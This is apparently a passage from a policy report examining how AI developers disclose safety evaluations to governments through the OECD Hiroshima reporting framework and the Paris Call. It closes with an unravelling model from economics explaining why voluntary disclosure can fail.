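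The vague wording matters more to a government than the totals. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". An official who reads such a sentence can't predict what the company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment. Some frameworks have become weaker over time without a public explanation. California's SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a developer that promises less is less likely to violate it.

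### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 countries wanted something more systematic, and began work on common rules for AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By December they had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions. They then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to monitor whether companies followed it. The OECD launched a public questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025.

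The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Most had an open text box for the answer. The framework includes a question on how a company shares the results of its risk evaluations with governments, researchers and others. A company could answer it by describing its practices in general terms, without naming an agency, a model or a result.

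The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework. It has more tick boxes and includes guidance on which questions suit developers and which suit companies that use other people's models. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to OECD (2026).

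By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports in the new round, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The French developer Mistral had promised a report in May but had not yet appeared on the list. Meta and xAI have not taken part in either round. Many of the new respondents are small consultancies or users of AI, such as the operator of the Paris metro. Their customers may find the answers useful, but a government can learn nothing from them about what the most advanced models can do.

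Two questions in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* are relevant to governments' access. A company must indicate whether any national AI safety institute is involved in testing its systems. It must also describe how it shares evaluation results, with options including confidential sharing and direct contact with safety institutes. If companies answered honestly, the public would have a common record of which developers work with these institutes.

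But the questions cover a company's general practice, not each model. A developer that let AISI test one model in the spring and withheld the next one in September could truthfully answer yes. The section on secure testing has the same weakness. It has checkboxes for isolating test systems from outside networks and for restricting their internet access, the controls that failed in the summer of 2026. A company that didn't know its test systems had an outside connection could tick both in good faith.

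According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. Companies must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting material and can remove a company from its online list for giving false information or acting against what it reported. But someone would first have to discover the discrepancy, and removal is a mild penalty for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

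### What the answers contain

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 submissions was fairly positive (OECD, 2025). It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, and that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. However, the OECD had not verified the submissions, so the findings describe what companies wrote, and larger companies have more people to write good answers.

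Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports were difficult to compare because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered a particular model while others covered the whole organisation. Most reports did not clearly separate what companies already did from what they planned to do. The reports described testing programmes but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score.

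The design of the first questionnaire was partly to blame. Companies could answer many of its questions by saying whether they did something, without revealing how well they did it. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which were best able to give detail, sometimes gave less and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an extreme case, because nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the company's own website. When asked how it shares the outcome of its risk evaluations with governments and others, Anthropic named two sections of that site. The report contains no results from tests of a model's capabilities. It does refer to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has some, but an official could have found that card without the report.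 Links also make a poor historical record, because a company can change the page behind them.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much more detailed. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had attacked GPT-4o before its launch, and that it had worked with the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo. These details help readers judge how much effort went into the testing. The report's answers on how OpenAI identifies and evaluates risks still give no scores and refer readers to system cards for the findings.

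OpenAI's submission says that a model with a "Critical" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before the company develops it any further. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability it rates as critical. If the rule was still in force, a government could ask what safeguards were in place at that point and who judged them sufficient. A public commitment gives an agency something specific to ask about in private, even when the published answer contains no evidence.

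### The Paris Call

France tried to get companies and governments to promise more through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

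The promise on incidents could be useful, because governments would not have to rely on the victim to report an attack, as they apparently had to with Hugging Face. The promise on testing adds much less, because a developer can decide a test is inappropriate, as Anthropic in effect did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI two months earlier.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Without the United States, it lacks the government most able to influence the leading developers, and it offers no protection if Washington again asks companies to withhold a model from an ally. Google's absence is weak evidence of secrecy, since it already lets both CAISI and AISI test its models. Meta's absence fits a longer pattern, since it has also not taken part in the OECD's questionnaire and has no announced agreement with CAISI.

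### Why silence might give a company away

Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, for why voluntary disclosure might work better than this record suggests. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it even if it is mediocre, because buyers will assume the worst if the seller stays silent.

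Suppose five developers have models with risk levels from 1, the safest, to 5, the most dangerous. Each knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. Customers and officials know that the levels run from 1 to 5 but not which developer has which, so they assume every silent developer has the average risk of the silent group. Every developer wants to look as safe as possible.

If all five are silent, everyone looks like a 3. The safest developer can prove that it is a 1, so it does. The average of the remaining four then rises to 3.5, which makes silence more costly for the developer at level 2, and so on:

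| Developers still silent | Their average risk | Next to disclose | How much safer it then looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 levels |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 levels |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3 | 1.0 level |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 levels |
| 5 | 5.0 | None | 0 |

The developer at level 4 gains by disclosing even a bad result, because people would otherwise group it with the worst. Only the most dangerous developer then stays silent, and the government can tell its level from that silence as clearly as from a report. The government therefore learns every developer's level without requiring any of them to disclose it.

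### Why it can fail for AI developers

The record so far looks different. In the study of the White House commitments, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven don't build frontier models and may have had little to report, but none of the eleven was forced to publish or singled out as the most dangerous for staying silent. Each of the argument's conditions is doubtful in this industry.

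Disclosure has a cost, for a start. A detailed report can help competitors and attackers, and after the export order of June 2026 a developer may also fear what officials will do with it. Let *c* be this cost, measured in risk levels. A developer at level *r* gains from disclosing only if

(average risk of the silent group) − *r* > *c*.

If disclosure costs 0.75, the developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 still disclose, but the one at level 4 stays silent because it would gain only 0.5. Officials then know that two developers are dangerous but not which is worse. If the cost is more than 2, even the safest developer stays silent. Sensitive results, such as those on biological weapons, probably cost the most to publish, so unravelling is least likely for the information governments most want.

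Developers can't easily prove their claims about safety. If a less safe developer can declare itself safe and nobody checks, the declaration is worthless, and a safe developer can't distinguish itself by making the same one. The OECD's questionnaire has this defect. A test by AISI or METR is better proof, but it shows what a model can do more convincingly than what it can't, and a developer that wants to look safe needs to prove what its model can't do.

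Some developers may have nothing to disclose because they haven't run the test. Suppose there are five more developers, one at each level from 1 to 5, that don't know their levels. Once the informed developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 have disclosed, the silent group consists of the informed developers at levels 4 and 5 and all five untested ones. Its average level is (4 + 5 + 15) ÷ 7, or about 3.4. The informed developer at level 4 would look more dangerous if it disclosed, so it stays silent and the process stops. Outsiders then estimate that the informed developer at level 5 is at about 3.4. A company might also choose not to run a test so that it can truthfully say it has no result.

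Finally, unravelling depends on people treating silence as bad news, and they often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number, and the first earned more the higher the guess. Players with high numbers usually revealed them, but many with low numbers stayed silent and earned more as a result, because the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence.

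Customers choosing an AI model are probably even less suspicious than the guessers, who knew that someone was hiding a number. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the respondents, who work on AI, were familiar with the OECD framework but didn't know it in detail. Few ordinary customers will notice that Meta never filed a report. Many also buy a model for what it can do, and a high score on a hacking test may attract a security company as much as it worries a government. A developer may therefore publish a result because it is alarming, whereas the argument predicts that companies with reassuring results will disclose first.

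A government could supply some of the missing suspicion towards companies that don't disclose. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. An agency could go further by asking every bidder for the same test result and treating a missing result as the worst possible one. A company that hadn't run the test would then have a reason to run it, and one with a mediocre result would do better to submit it than withhold it, provided that the agency could check it.
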